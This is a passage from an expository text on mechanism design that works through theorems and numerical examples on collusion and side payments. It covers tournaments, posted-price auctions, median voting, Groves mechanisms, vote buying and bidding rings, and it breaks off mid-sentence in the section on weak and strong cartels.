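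Suppose Ann beats Bea, Bea beats Cat, and Cat beats Ann, and the rule gives each a one-third chance of winning. If Cat throws her match against Ann, Ann is undefeated and wins for certain. Cat's chance falls by one-third but Ann's rises by two-thirds, so players who share the prize money freely will make this deal. No fair rule can prevent every such deal. Earlier work found fair rules that are safe when no player will accept any reduction in her own chance of winning to help a partner.

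Pennock and colleagues study the cases in between. They assume that a player accepts a loss only if the partner gains more than some multiple of it. They prove that no fair rule is safe when the multiple is below two. At exactly two, which is equivalent to losing half of every side payment, a computer search found safe and fair rules for up to six players, and they conjecture that such rules exist for any number. The existing rules they examined need a multiple that grows at least in proportion to the number of players. Losses on side payments may therefore make safe and fair tournament rules possible, but the losses would have to be very large.

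### One private number means posted prices

Private goods look more promising than roads because the theorem about constant rules does not apply to them. In the standard model, Ana values a ticket for herself but doesn't care whether Ben gets one, so her valuations can't rank every outcome in every way. Payoffs still have to be flat, and Goldberg and Hartline work out what this means when each person's only private information is how much they value getting the service. They assume that people who don't get the service neither pay nor receive anything, and that nobody pays more than they bid. Under these conditions, a rule is 2-truthful if and only if it is a posted price, meaning a take-it-or-leave-it price that does not depend on anyone's report.

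In the earlier auction, Ann's price is always 10, while Bob's price is 10 if Ann buys and 1 if she refuses. Bob values the good at 11, so he gains 9 when Ann refuses and would pay her at most 9 to do so. If Ann values the good at 20, refusing costs her 10, so her stake seems to protect the rule from bribery.

Ann's lie of reporting 10 when she values the good at 20 can be split into ten smaller lies, each told by an Ann with a different value. The first values the good at 20 and reports 19, the second values it at 19 and reports 18, and so on down to the tenth, who values it at 11 and reports 10. The first nine lies change nothing, because these Anns still buy at a price of 10. The tenth makes Ann refuse, since a bid of exactly 10 counts as a refusal in this auction. That lie costs her only 1, and Bob still gains 9. The rule has to be safe from bribes for every value Ann might have, so it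 fails if it is unsafe when her value is 11. With one-cent steps, the last lie would cost her only a cent.

Goldberg and Hartline's proof turns this into a general argument, which also covers rules that use lotteries. Hold all reports except Ann's fixed, and let *x*(*b*) be the probability that she gets the service when she reports *b*. A known result about strategy-proof rules is that *x* never falls as *b* rises, and that *x* also determines her expected payment:

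*p*(*b*) = *b* · *x*(*b*) − ∫₀ᵇ *x*(*z*) d*z*

If Ann's true value is *v* and she reports a higher number *b*, her expected payoff therefore falls by

(*b* − *v*) · *x*(*b*) − ∫ᵥᵇ *x*(*z*) d*z* ≤ (*b* − *v*) · [*x*(*b*) − *x*(*v*)].

The inequality holds because *x*(*z*) ≥ *x*(*v*) for every *z* between *v* and *b*. Under a 2-truthful rule, Bob can't gain more from the lie than Ann loses, so his gain is also at most (*b* − *v*) · [*x*(*b*) − *x*(*v*)].

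Next, divide the distance from *v* to *b* into *k* equal steps, and apply this bound to each step as if Ann's true value were at its start. Each step has length (*b* − *v*)/*k*, so Bob's gain from one step is at most (*b* − *v*)/*k* times the increase in *x* over that step. Bob's payoff depends on what Ann reports and not on what she really thinks, so his gains from the separate steps add up to his gain from the whole lie. The increases in *x* add up as well, to *x*(*b*) − *x*(*v*). Bob's gain from the whole lie is therefore at most

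(1/*k*) · (*b* − *v*) · [*x*(*b*) − *x*(*v*)].

This is true for every *k*, however large, so Bob cannot gain. The same argument works for lies in the other direction. Changing Ann's report from *v* to *b* has the opposite effect on Bob of changing it from *b* to *v*. Since neither change can help him, Ann's report has no effect on his payoff.

This is true whatever Bob's value is, so Ann's report cannot affect his chance of getting the service or what he pays for it. In a rule without lotteries, Bob faces a price that nobody else's report can change. The same conclusion holds if only a fraction *λ* of Bob's money reaches Ann, because the bound on his gain becomes 1/*λ* times larger but still goes to zero as *k* grows.

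A mechanism that withstands bribes between any two participants must set prices without using any bids. These posted prices also withstand larger coalitions, because no member's report affects anyone else. A designer who worries only about pairs therefore has no more freedom than one who worries about groups of every size, and setting prices this way can greatly reduce revenue and efficiency.

### How far the posted-price result reaches

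A fixed price does not rule out profitable bribes if goods can run out. Suppose a seller has one painting, sets a price of 50 and draws lots among those who accept. Ann values the painting at 90 and Bob at 60. If both accept, each has an even chance, and their expected gains are 20 and 5. If Ann pays Bob to decline, she gains 40 for certain before the bribe, so together they are 15 better off. The price is fixed, but Bob's report still affects Ann's chances, so this is not a posted price in Goldberg and Hartline's sense.

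Colluders can also use rationing against outsiders. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that groups facing a fixed price may overbid to get more of the items. In the lottery, Ann could ask a friend who values the painting at 20 to accept too and pass the painting on to her if he wins, which would cut Bob's chance from a half to a third. The seller's revenue stays the same, but buyers outside the group are worse off.

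Participants can exchange goods as well as money. If Ann's price is 10 and Bob's is 30, Ann can buy for him. Goldberg and Hartline observe that a rule must offer everybody the same price to be reallocation-proof, meaning that it withstands both kinds of exchange.

The step from two colluders to any number also holds in a setting where users may have good reasons to shade their bids even when acting alone. Gafni (2025), in *A Small Collusion is All You Need*, studies auctions for space on a blockchain, where the miner can again be part of the coalition. Some rules withstand the miner together with any one user but fail against the miner and two users. Gafni proves that there are no further gaps, so that a rule which withstands the miner and any two users withstands the miner and any number. (The proof needs a condition on ties. If a bidder gains nothing either way, whether they get space must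 not depend on how a losing bidder bids.)

This proof also breaks the coalition's lie into smaller steps. Only one user changes their bid in each step, and at least one step must be profitable for the coalition on its own. But that step may not contain a profitable pair. The user who changes their bid might lose 10 while three others gain 4 each, so the group gains 2 but no single beneficiary gains enough to cover the bribe. Gafni then shows that if the bid changes gradually, there is always a point where that user loses almost nothing and the beneficiaries still gain.

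Gafni finds that if space is unlimited and users must also have no reason to lie on their own, the only rules that survive are posted prices with all payments burned (taken out of circulation), so that the miner gets none of the money. Burning the payments stops the secret refunds that Ferreira and colleagues describe, because the miner would have to fund any refund with their own money.

Posted prices can also arise when side payments are ruled out. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, study one seller and one buyer who may trade several goods. They require that the rule passes the strong test, which allows no side payments, that neither side ever ends up worse off than without trade, and that the buyer never gets goods for free. The only deterministic strategy-proof rules that meet these conditions have a fixed list of bundles, each larger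 than the last, with prices set in advance. Each side names its favourite bundle, and they trade the smaller of the two.

That result is more restrictive than the one for cost sharing, where Moulin and Shenker's equal-share rule passes the strong test even though each person's price depends on who else joins. With only two traders and many possible values, it is apparently much harder for a rule to pass if one side's report can change the other side's price.

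### The median voter

One rule that survives such bribes is median voting. Suppose a town has to decide where along a street to put a bus stop. Each resident has an ideal location, or peak, and loses 1 for every unit of distance between it and the stop. Residents report their peaks, and the town puts the stop at the median. The rule itself involves no payments.

*Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, a 2021 survey, explains that no resident can gain by lying on their own, because a resident can move the median only by claiming a peak on its other side, which pushes the median further from their true peak. Groups do no better if their members can't pay each other. In this setting, according to *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021), every strategy-proof rule also passes the weak test.

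The median rule is also bribe-proof, as Schummer notes. If a resident's lie moves the stop by a distance *d*, the stop moves away from that resident, who loses exactly *d*. The briber gets at most *d* closer to the stop, so the briber's gain never exceeds the bribe needed to compensate the resident.

But a coalition of three can manipulate the median rule. If five residents have peaks at 0, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the stop goes at 5. If the resident at 5 instead reports 9, the reports become 0, 4, 9, 9 and 10, and the stop moves to 9.

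| Resident's peak | Distance when all are honest | Distance after the lie | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The residents at 9 and 10 each gain 4 and the resident at 5 loses 4, so neither winner alone has a surplus to share with the resident at 5. Together, the three gain 4. If the two winners each pay 2.70, the resident at 5 collects 5.40 and all three come out ahead. The street is 4 worse off overall, because the residents at 0 and 4 lose 8 between them.

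Gafni's small steps rule out this situation for blockchain fees. Small steps don't help the colluders here because the V has a sharp point. A lie that moves the stop by a tenth of a unit leaves the median resident a tenth worse off, and each further tenth adds the same loss. Nobody is close to indifferent about moving the stop, so nobody's vote can be bought cheaply.

If payoffs have no sharp point at their peak, a single bribe can manipulate the rule. For example, if a resident's loss is the square of the distance, moving the stop from 5 to 6 raises the loss of the resident at 5 by only 1 and lowers the loss of the resident at 9 by 7, from 16 to 9. Schummer points out that this happens with any smooth payoff, because such a payoff is nearly flat at its peak. It also happens when some people care more than others. If the resident at 9 loses 3 per unit of distance and the resident at 5 loses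 1, the same move lowers the loss of the resident at 9 by 3 and raises the loss of the resident at 5 by 1.

The rule also fails if the stop can go only at whole numbers. A median resident whose peak is 5.5 doesn't care whether the stop is at 5 or 6, and the resident at 9 will pay for 6. If the median resident's peak is 5.4, moving the stop from 5 to 6 leaves them 0.2 worse off and the resident at 9 better off by 1, so a bribe between those amounts benefits both.

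The median rule withstands bribes only when the options form a continuous line and everyone's loss rises with distance at the same constant rate. I expect few real electorates to meet these conditions, so the rule is more useful for showing where Schummer's theorem stops applying than as a practical defence.

### When people can pay only with the good itself

When preferences are quasi-linear in money, a participant who loses nothing by misreporting will accept any positive bribe to do so, because more money always makes them better off. This need not hold if participants can bribe each other only with the good that the rule allocates and can have too much of it.

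Massó and Neme (2007), in *Bribe-proof Rules in the Division Problem*, consider a fixed amount of a good, or of work, which a group has to divide completely. Each person has an ideal share and, on either side of it, prefers shares closer to it. Colluders can redistribute their shares afterwards but have no money. Massó and Neme show that the bribe-proof rules here form a large family, which consists of the rules that are efficient, strategy-proof and satisfy a mild condition. The condition is that if a change in one person's report raises that person's share, nobody else's share may rise, unless the person gets exactly the ideal share they report both before and after the change.

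The uniform rule is the best-known member of the family. When people want more than there is, it gives each person the smaller of their ideal share and a common cap. If three people with ideal shares of 2, 5 and 6 divide 10 units, the cap is 4 and they get 2, 4 and 4. Wakayama (2006), in *A Maximal Domain for the Existence of Bribe-proof Rules*, proves that the uniform rule is the only one that withstands bribes between pairs and treats people with the same preferences equally well.

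The uniform rule's protection against bribes is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the first person claims to want 3. The cap falls to 3.5, and the shares become 3, 3.5 and 3.5. The first person can then give 1 unit to the third, who ends up with 4.5 instead of 4. The first person is back at 2, no better or worse off. Massó and Neme don't count this as a bribe because they require the liar to gain strictly, and they acknowledge that the uniform rule would fail if indifference were enough. If the first person also received one cent, it would be a bribe under their definition too.

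### Gaps between the possible values

Schummer's proof and Goldberg and Hartline's both move through nearby values, so neither applies across a gap between possible values. If a person's value must be either 10 or 20, for example, there may be no indifferent person for a briber to approach.

Schummer uses gaps to show that a bribe-proof rule can fail even the weak test, without any side payments. Two people each have one of two types, and there are four outcomes and no money. If both truly have the first type, their payoffs are as follows.

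| Who lies | Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *a* | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | *c* | −10 | 2 |
| Only the second | *b* | 2 | −10 |
| Both | *d* | 1 | 1 |

If only one participant lies, the liar loses 10 and the other gains only 2, so no bribe can make the lie worthwhile for both. If both lie, each gains 1 without any payment. The rule is also bribe-proof for the other combinations of types. Bribe-proofness doesn't rule out the joint lie because it considers only one liar at a time. On a connected domain with finitely many outcomes, every bribe-proof rule is all-dictatorial, so no group can manipulate it.

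Gaps between possible costs can also help the designer. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) studies problems such as buying a path through a network, where each link belongs to a different owner with a private cost. If each cost can take only two values, the designer can choose the cheapest path and pay each owner on it the midpoint of those values.

Suppose a path consists of two links, owned by Ann and Bob, and each link costs its owner either 10 or 20. The designer can also use another route at a known cost. Under the midpoint rule, each owner on the chosen path receives 15, so an owner with a cost of 10 gains 5 and one with a cost of 20 loses 5.

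Suppose a path costs Ann 10 and Bob 20, and the other route costs 35. The designer uses their path and pays each of them 15, so Bob loses 5. If Ann reports 20, the path seems to cost 40 and the designer takes the other route. Bob saves 5 but Ann gives up 5, so no bribe could leave both better off. If each were paid 14 instead, Bob would save 6 and Ann would give up only 4, so Bob could bribe Ann with 5 and both would gain.

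A payment above 15 creates the opposite problem. Suppose the other route costs 25, so the designer uses it when Ann's cost is 10 and Bob's is 20. If the payment were 16, Bob could report 10 and get the path chosen. He would lose 4 and Ann would gain 6, so she could bribe him to do it. At 15, his loss would equal her gain.

This also works for larger networks. If the designer breaks ties in a fixed order, an owner's report can change the chosen path only by adding or removing that owner's own link. An owner who lies to change the path always loses 5, and no other single owner can gain more than 5 from the lie. But owners with high costs don't recover them, so the designer needs some way to make them take part.

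Three owners can still manipulate the rule. Suppose Ann, whose cost is 10, is on a path with Bob and Carl, whose costs are 20 each. The other route costs 55. The path costs 50, so the designer uses it, and Bob and Carl lose 5 each. If Ann reports 20, the path appears to cost 60, so the designer chooses the other route. Ann gives up 5, but Bob and Carl save 10 between them, so they can compensate her.

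A single bribe works again if Ann has a third possible cost, 14. Bob's cost is still 20 and the other route's is 35. Ann and Bob's path costs 34, so the designer uses it and pays each of them 15. Ann earns only 1, so a small bribe from Bob would persuade her to report 20, which would spare him his loss of 5.

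## What do side payments change in decisions about public goods?

A town can decide where to put a bus stop by asking people only where they want it. An efficient rule for a yes-or-no project also requires people to report how much they value the project, and under a Groves mechanism what each person pays depends on the others' reports. A group can therefore misreport to change the decision, the charges or both.

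Green and Laffont give an example under the pivotal rule in which three people have net values of −3, 1 and 1 for a project. Honest reports sum to −1, so the project fails, and the opponent pays 2 because the project would have gone ahead without that report. If the two supporters each report 3 instead, the sum is 3 and the project goes ahead. Neither supporter pays, because removing either one's report leaves a sum of zero, which is still enough for the project to go ahead. Each supporter gains 1.

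Neither supporter could gain this way alone, because one who reported 3 while the other reported honestly would get the project but pay 2 for something worth 1. When both report 3, both gain, so they need no side payment. As with Ana and Ben's lie, the risk comes from the reports of people outside the coalition. If the opponent reported −5 instead of −3, each supporter would end up 1 worse off than with honest reports.

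### When an opponent sells support

Now suppose the three values are 5, −4 and −4. Honest reports sum to −3, so the project fails. Each opponent pays 1, because removing that opponent's report would raise the total to 1. If the supporter and one opponent both report 20, the project goes ahead and nobody pays the mechanism anything.

| Payoff | Supporter | Opponent in the deal | Other opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
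| All honest | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Two report 20 | 5 | −4 | −4 |
| After a side payment of 4 | 1 | 0 | −4 |

The supporter gains 5 and the opponent in the deal loses 3, so any payment between 3 and 5 leaves both better off. The project costs the three people 3 more than it is worth to them, and the opponent left out of the deal bears the loss.

As long as the opponent lies, the supporter could honestly report 5 and the result would be the same. The supporter's exaggeration protects the opponent from having to pay, because when both report 20, neither pays unless the third person reports less than −20. Unlike Ben in the road referendum, the opponent has no reason to break the promise. Once the supporter reports 20, the project goes ahead even if the opponent honestly reports −4, and the opponent would have to pay 16 to stop it with a report below −16.

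Supporters and opponents need side payments to make such a deal. Without them, nobody gains from overturning a decision they prefer, even if the lie removes every charge. Under the pivotal rule, an honest person never pays more than the chosen decision is worth to them. An opponent with a value of −4 therefore ends up with at least −4 when the project fails, which is the best they could get if it went ahead.

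Side payments also let the other side make a counteroffer. If the second opponent hears about the deal, the two opponents can each report −6 instead, so the project fails and neither pays anything. The second opponent would give up to 4 to avoid ending at −4, so the first could end up with as much as 4. The supporter can offer the first opponent at most 5, which leaves that person with no more than 1 after losing 4 from the project. The supporter is outbid, and the town makes the right decision. The harmful deal therefore works only if one of the losers doesn't hear about it in time or can't pay.

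### Why no efficient rule can prevent this

Bennett and Conn and, independently, Green and Laffont proved that if people may hold any values, no efficient, strategy-proof rule is also group strategy-proof with side payments. This holds for the pivotal rule and for every other Groves mechanism, whatever the choice of *h*, the part of a person's payment that depends only on other people's reports.

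The proof calculates a coalition's total transfer in two ways and shows that the results conflict. Let Ana report *a* and Ben report *b*, while everybody else reports zero, so the project goes ahead if *a* + *b* is at least zero. An efficient, strategy-proof rule must be a Groves mechanism, so Ana receives *b* + *h*(Ana) if the project goes ahead and *h*(Ana) if it fails. Here *h*(Ana) can depend on Ben's report but not on hers. Ben's transfer has the same form. Together they receive

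- *a* + *b* + *h*(Ana) + *h*(Ben) if the project goes ahead, and
- *h*(Ana) + *h*(Ben) if it fails.

With side payments, the pair acts like one person whose value is the sum of theirs. If their total transfer varied among reports that led to the same decision, they would choose the report that gave them the most. If it were higher with the project than without it, they would sometimes push through a project whose total value was slightly negative, and if it were lower, they would sometimes block a good one. The pair must therefore receive the same total transfer, *K*, whatever they report.

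So *h*(Ana) + *h*(Ben) must equal *K* − (*a* + *b*) if the project goes ahead and *K* if it does not. Suppose each of them reports either 1 or −1.

| Ana's report | Ben's report | Required value of *h*(Ana) + *h*(Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *K* − 2 |
| −1 | −1 | *K* |
| 1 | −1 | *K* |
| −1 | 1 | *K* |

The first two rows add up to 2*K* − 2 and the last two to 2*K*. But both pairs add the same four numbers, because *h*(Ana) takes one value when Ben reports 1 and another when he reports −1, and each value appears once in each pair. The same is true of *h*(Ben), so no choice of *h* can satisfy all four rows.

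A Groves mechanism in effect credits Ana with Ben's value and Ben with Ana's. If the pair acts as one person, it should be credited only with the values of outsiders. The extra credit depends on both reports, but the only term available to cancel it in each person's transfer cannot depend on that person's own report.

### Coalitions of one fixed size

Green and Laffont next ask whether a rule could at least stop coalitions of the most dangerous size. A rule that stops every trio may not stop every pair, because a pair may profit at the expense of the person who would be the third member. Larger coalitions have more to gain, so a designer might accept some cheating by pairs in exchange for protection against groups of ten.

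Their second theorem rules this out too. For any size above one, no efficient, strategy-proof rule withstands coalitions of that size. Their proof eliminates the *h* terms through a long series of subtractions, but a three-person case shows the idea. Let each member report either 1 or −2, with outsiders again at zero. The total is positive only when all three report 1. In that case the three *h* terms must sum to *K* − 6, because the extra credit is now twice the total of 3. In the other seven combinations they must sum to *K*.

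The required sums for the four combinations with an even number of −2s add up to 4*K* − 6, and those for the other four add up to 4*K*. Changing one member's report turns an even combination into an odd one without changing that member's own *h*, so every *h* term appears equally often in both totals. The totals should therefore be equal, but they differ by 6.

The conflict comes from asking people to be honest both when they act alone and when they act as a group. If the designer knew which coalitions had formed, the rule could treat each one as a single participant.

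Laffont and Maskin extend the result to projects that can vary in size, such as a park, using calculus instead of particular reports. Among *n* people, no efficient rule with smooth payments withstands every coalition of a given size, for any size from 2 to *n* − 1. They also show that an efficient rule withstands a coalition of everybody exactly when the payments always sum to zero. Otherwise, members' payments to the mechanism leave the group, which gives it a reason to manipulate the rule.

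A Groves mechanism can sometimes withstand side payments within one named coalition. Suppose each of four people values a park of size *K* at *θK* − *K*²/2, where *θ* is private. A Groves mechanism can withstand the coalition of the first three people, as well as each person acting alone. The excess credit that the trio's *h* terms must cancel is (*θ*₁ + *θ*₂ + *θ*₃ + *θ*₄)²/4, and each term in its expansion involves at most two people's *θ*s. The third member's *h* can cancel the product of the first two members' *θ*s because it may depend on both of their reports, but a pair has no third member to do this. The method also fails for a yes-or-no project, because whether the total value is above zero depends on all three reports at once. Even for the park, no rule withstands every possible trio.

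### Does the problem fade in a large population?

Green and Laffont thought Groves mechanisms could still be useful despite their theorems. They argued that a small group in a large population has little to gain from manipulating the mechanism.

Green and Laffont assume that each of *N* people has a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. A coalition doesn't know the outsiders' reports, but it knows that their total is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation √*N*. The coalition maximises its total expected payoff under the pivotal rule. They show that its members should all report the same number, which approaches the coalition's total value as the population grows. In a large population, two people who each value the project at 1 should therefore each report about 2. Members with equal values share the gain equally, so they don't need side payments.

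With 10,000 people, the outsiders' total has a standard deviation of 100. The pair's lie raises their combined report from 2 to 4, which changes the decision only if the outsiders' total falls between −4 and −2. The chance of that is about 0.8 per cent. The project is worth 1 to each of them, and after charges each gains about 0.002 on average from the lie. With 100 people, each would gain about ten times as much.

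For a coalition with *n* members and a total value of *V*, Green and Laffont find that the expected gain per member is at most of the order of *nV*²/√*N*. Since *V* is at most *n* times the highest value in the population, and that highest value grows very slowly with *N*, the gain is roughly limited by *n*³/√*N*. It shrinks to zero as long as *n* stays below the sixth root of *N*. For a city of a million people, the sixth root is 10. (Their introduction gives the limit as the square root, but the proof supports only the sixth root.)

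The final result sets a minimum gain per member, which can be any fixed positive amount. As the population grows, the chance that any coalition below the size limit could give each member more than this minimum goes to zero. The minimum is needed because some group can nearly always gain a tiny amount. Green and Laffont justify the minimum by the cost of finding partners and agreeing on a plan.

I don't think this settles the matter, because the pair can gain far more from a much larger lie. Suppose the two people in the population of 10,000 each report 1,000 instead of 2. The project goes ahead unless the outsiders' total is below −2,000, and neither of the two pays anything unless it is below −1,000, which is ten standard deviations below the mean. They almost certainly get the project without paying anything. With honest reports, it would have gone ahead about 51 per cent of the time,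 so each gains about 0.49. A larger population doesn't reduce this gain, since the pair can report larger numbers.

Green and Laffont's calculation misses this lie because it solves for the report at which a little more exaggeration no longer benefits the coalition. Near the honest report, exaggeration increases the expected charges, and the calculation finds the best modest lie. But the expected charges fall once each member's report exceeds any total the outsiders are likely to reach. The theorem therefore needs a limit on reports, which their model does not impose.

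A cap would restore much of their conclusion. If nobody could report more than 5 in either direction, a coalition of *n* could contribute at most 5*n* to the total, so its size would have to grow in proportion to √*N* for it to have much influence. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) shows something similar for elections. In the random electorates it studies, a coalition whose size is a large enough multiple of the square root of the number of voters can elect any candidate with a probability close to 1. In an electorate of a million, that is some multiple of a thousand people. However, a capped rule would no longer be efficient when some people's true values exceeded the cap.

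The possibility of other liars is another deterrent, because the pair's huge reports are safe only if everybody else is honest. If two opponents each reported −1,000, the four reports would cancel, and the honest majority would decide. The pair on the winning side would then pay roughly 1,000 each for a decision worth about 1 to them. Green and Laffont also say that gross exaggeration would be easy to spot, which is plausible for a report of 1,000 when almost everybody else's is between −3 and 3.

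Side payments probably matter less in this setting than in the three-person cases. In a large population, a supporter can easily find another supporter who will lie without being paid, and a supporter and an opponent have less to gain together because their values partly cancel. Payments are more useful when the population is small or when few people share one's view.

### Groups that win without paying anyone

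Green and Laffont dismiss very large coalitions because their members would be tempted to free-ride and the groups would be expensive to police and easy to infiltrate. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2016) disagree, showing in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* that a large group may not need any policing.

In one example, ten people consider a project that costs 4 per head. Seven of them value it at 3 and three value it at 10, before any payment. The total value is 51 and the cost is 40, so an efficient rule builds the project. Under the pivotal rule, no single report is decisive, so each person pays only 4, and the seven lose 1 each. If the seven all report zero instead, the reported total falls to 30, the project isn't built and nobody pays. Each of the seven gains 1, while the other three lose 6 each.

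No member of this group has a reason to defect, because if the other six report zero, the seventh can report 3 or zero without changing the decision or their own bill. With a yes-or-no project, most people are not decisive, so honesty is one of many equally good replies, whereas in *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* it is always a person's only best reply.

Some of the manipulations in the earlier literature matter less as the population grows. A coalition that lies only to avoid charges needs somebody to be close to decisive. In a version of the example with *n* people, the pivotal rule collects extra money only if the average value falls between 4 − 4/*n* and 4 + 6/*n*, a range that shrinks towards a single point as *n* grows. But the people who value the project at 3 can still stop it by lying, whether they make up 70 per cent of a village or of a country.

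### Why only voting survives

Bierbrauer and Hellwig ask which rules remain if such groups are a threat. Their coalitions have less power than those in Bennett and Conn's theorem, notably because they cannot make side payments. A coalition's plan must leave no member worse off and at least one better off. Each member's report must be a best reply to the others' reports, and no smaller group within the coalition may want to deviate. But the rule must be safe whatever the members believe about other people, including when they know everybody's values.

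They consider strategy-proof rules that treat everybody alike, and first prove that everybody must pay the same amount, which can depend only on whether the project goes ahead. As in Mitra and Mutuswami's queues, if I can change my report without changing the decision or my own bill, your bill must stay the same too. Suppose the project does not go ahead, and lower people's reports to zero one at a time. The decision stays the same each time, so nobody's bill changes. At the end all the reports are identical, so all the bills must be too, which means they were equal from the start. The same argument works for projects that go ahead, with reports raised to the maximum.

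When everyone pays the same amount, the population splits into people who gain from the project and people who lose from it. Bierbrauer and Hellwig prove that the decision can depend only on how many people are on each side. If it also depended on how much they cared, there would be two situations with the same number of gainers, one where the project goes ahead (Yes) and one where it fails (No). The reports from these situations could then be mixed, with the gainers reporting as they do in Yes and the losers as they do in No.

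If the project is rejected under the mixed reports, the losers in Yes can stop it by reporting as they would in No. If it is approved under those reports, the gainers in No can get it built by reporting as they would in Yes. In either case, one of the two groups can manipulate the rule.

The remaining rules are votes with a fixed threshold, such as majority voting, and they are often inefficient. In the example where three people value the project at 10, it is worth building only if at least four of the others value it at 3. But with equal cost shares, a vote can't distinguish people at 3 from people at zero, because both groups oppose the project. Bierbrauer and Hellwig point out that one way around this is to charge everybody 1.10 when the project fails, since people at 3 would then prefer to lose 1 by building it. The town could require seven votes in favour and would build the project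 exactly when it was worth building, but it would waste 1.10 per head every time the project failed.

### Vote buying

Allowing side payments cannot make any additional rule safe from group manipulation, so voting rules are still the only ones that can be safe. But Bierbrauer and Hellwig think that payments would probably make some voting rules fail, and their numbers show how.

Suppose ten people vote on a project that needs six votes to pass, and everybody pays 4 if it goes ahead. One person values it at 10, five value it at 3 and four value it at zero. Without side payments the project fails, because only the first person gains from it. That gain is 6, and the five who value the project at 3 lose only 1 each. If the first person pays each of the five 1.10 to vote yes, the project passes. The first person spends 5.50 and ends up 0.50 ahead, and each of the five ends up 0.10 ahead. The other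 four lose 4 each, and the project costs 40 but is worth only 25 to the group.

Vote buying can also correct a bad decision. Suppose ten people would each pay 4 for a project that seven of them value at 3 and three value at 10. The project is worth building, since its total value is 51 and its cost is 40, but it gets only three of the six votes it needs. One supporter could buy the three missing votes for a little over 1 each and still gain almost 3. Votes don't reflect how much people care about the project, and payments add this information, but only for the people who are part of the deal.

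Bierbrauer and Hellwig conjecture that side payments become less effective in large populations, and they prove a version of this in *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (2015). Their model has so many people that no individual affects the decision, and a coalition's plan has to work whatever its members believe about everybody else. The coalition's organiser doesn't know how much each member values the project and has to ask. Since a member's answer can't affect the project, each member gives whichever answer earns the largest side payment, so every member must receive the same amount. Nobody joins if that amount is negative, and the organiser loses money if it is positive, so it must be zero.

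This explains why a large group of ordinary voters would struggle to raise money from its members to buy votes. It doesn't cover a contractor who expects to earn millions from building the road, because nobody in the model has such a large stake. The result also assumes that side deals must work for all beliefs. Without this assumption, members who disagree about how likely an outcome is could bet with each other. Bierbrauer and Hellwig warn that the expected gains from such bets could outweigh any concern about the project, and that perhaps no rule would be safe.

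### Protection on average

A designer who wants to keep efficiency can weaken the guarantee instead. The impossibility results above all require honesty to be the best policy whatever outsiders report. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* requires this only on average, and gives a rule that is efficient, always balances its budget and withstands coalitions that share money, provided that people's values are independent and the designer knows how they are distributed.

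The rule processes the reports in a fixed order. Whenever a report changes the payoff that another person can expect from the project, that person pays the reporter the amount of any gain, or receives from the reporter the amount of any loss. Suppose three people each have a value of −6 or 10, with equal probability, and the project goes ahead if the total is positive. Before anybody reports, each can expect a payoff of 3. They then report −6, −6 and 10.

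1. The first report lowers the expected payoffs of the other two from 3 to 2.5, so the first person pays each of them 0.5.
2. The second report means that the project will certainly fail. The first person's expected payoff rises from −1.5 to zero, so they pay the second person 1.5. The third person's falls from 2.5 to zero, so the second person pays them 2.5.
3. The third report changes nothing, so nobody pays for it.

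Overall, the first person pays 2.5, the second pays 0.5 and the third receives 3.

Under this rule, an honest person's payoff, averaged over their own two possible values, is 3 whatever the other two report. Together, the three can average at most 9. If two collude and the third is honest, the third still averages 3, so the pair together can average at most 6, which they already get by being honest. This holds even if the two know each other's values and can pay each other, because no pair of reports changes the third person's average.

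The protection fails if people also know the outsider's value. Suppose the rule averages the payments over all possible orders, and all three people value the project at 10. Honest reports lead to no payments. If one person reports −6 instead, the project still goes ahead, and the other two pay that person 1 each. Someone sure of the others' values could therefore gain 2 by lying, without a coalition. But if one of the others actually valued the project at −6, the same lie would stop a project worth 10 to the liar.

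## What do side payments change in auctions and procurement?

A town builds a road for everyone or for no one, so people who want the same decision can all gain from a lie. But an auction for one painting has only one winner, and the bidders who hold back to keep the price down get nothing from the sale. A bidding ring (a coalition of bidders) therefore has to choose a winner and give its other members a reason to hold back. How well it can do this depends largely on whether its members can pay each other.

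### Weak and strong cartels

*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) compares weak cartels, whose members cannot make side payments, with strong cartels, whose members can make them and can also keep new bidders out. It shows that a weak cartel can do no better than have its members submit identical bids, whereas a strong cartel in effect auctions the good again among its members.

Suppose two bidders want a painting. Each bidder's value for it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each knows only their own value. The seller holds an ordinary sealed-bid auction with no reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept).

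If the bidders compete, each bids half their value and the one with the higher value wins. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the price and the bidders' total surplus each average 1/3. In a weak cartel, both bid zero and the seller draws lots. The winner pays nothing, but their value averages only 1/2. In a strong cartel, the bidder with the higher value gets the painting for nothing and compensates the other.

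| | Winner's average value | Average price | Bidders' total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weak cartel | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Strong cartel | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Both cartels cost the seller 1/3. The members of the strong cartel gain the full 1/3. The members of the weak cartel gain only 1/6, and the other 1/6 is lost because half the time the painting goes to the bidder who values it less.

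The weak cartel can't avoid this waste by asking its members what the painting is worth to them, because everyone would name a high value to get a free painting. Without side payments, the only way to discourage exaggeration is to require higher bids from members who claim high values, and that money goes to the seller.

Whether this is ever worth doing depends on the distribution of values. Let *F*(*v*) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most *v*, and *f*(*v*) the density at *v*. According to *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023), identical bids are best under the condition that (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*) does not increase with *v*.

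To see why, let *q*(*v*) be a member's chance of winning with value *v*. Honest reporting requires that *q* never falls as *v* rises. It also fixes the member's payoff, which starts at zero for a value equal to the reserve price and then rises at the rate *q*(*v*). Averaged over all possible values, the payoff equals the average of

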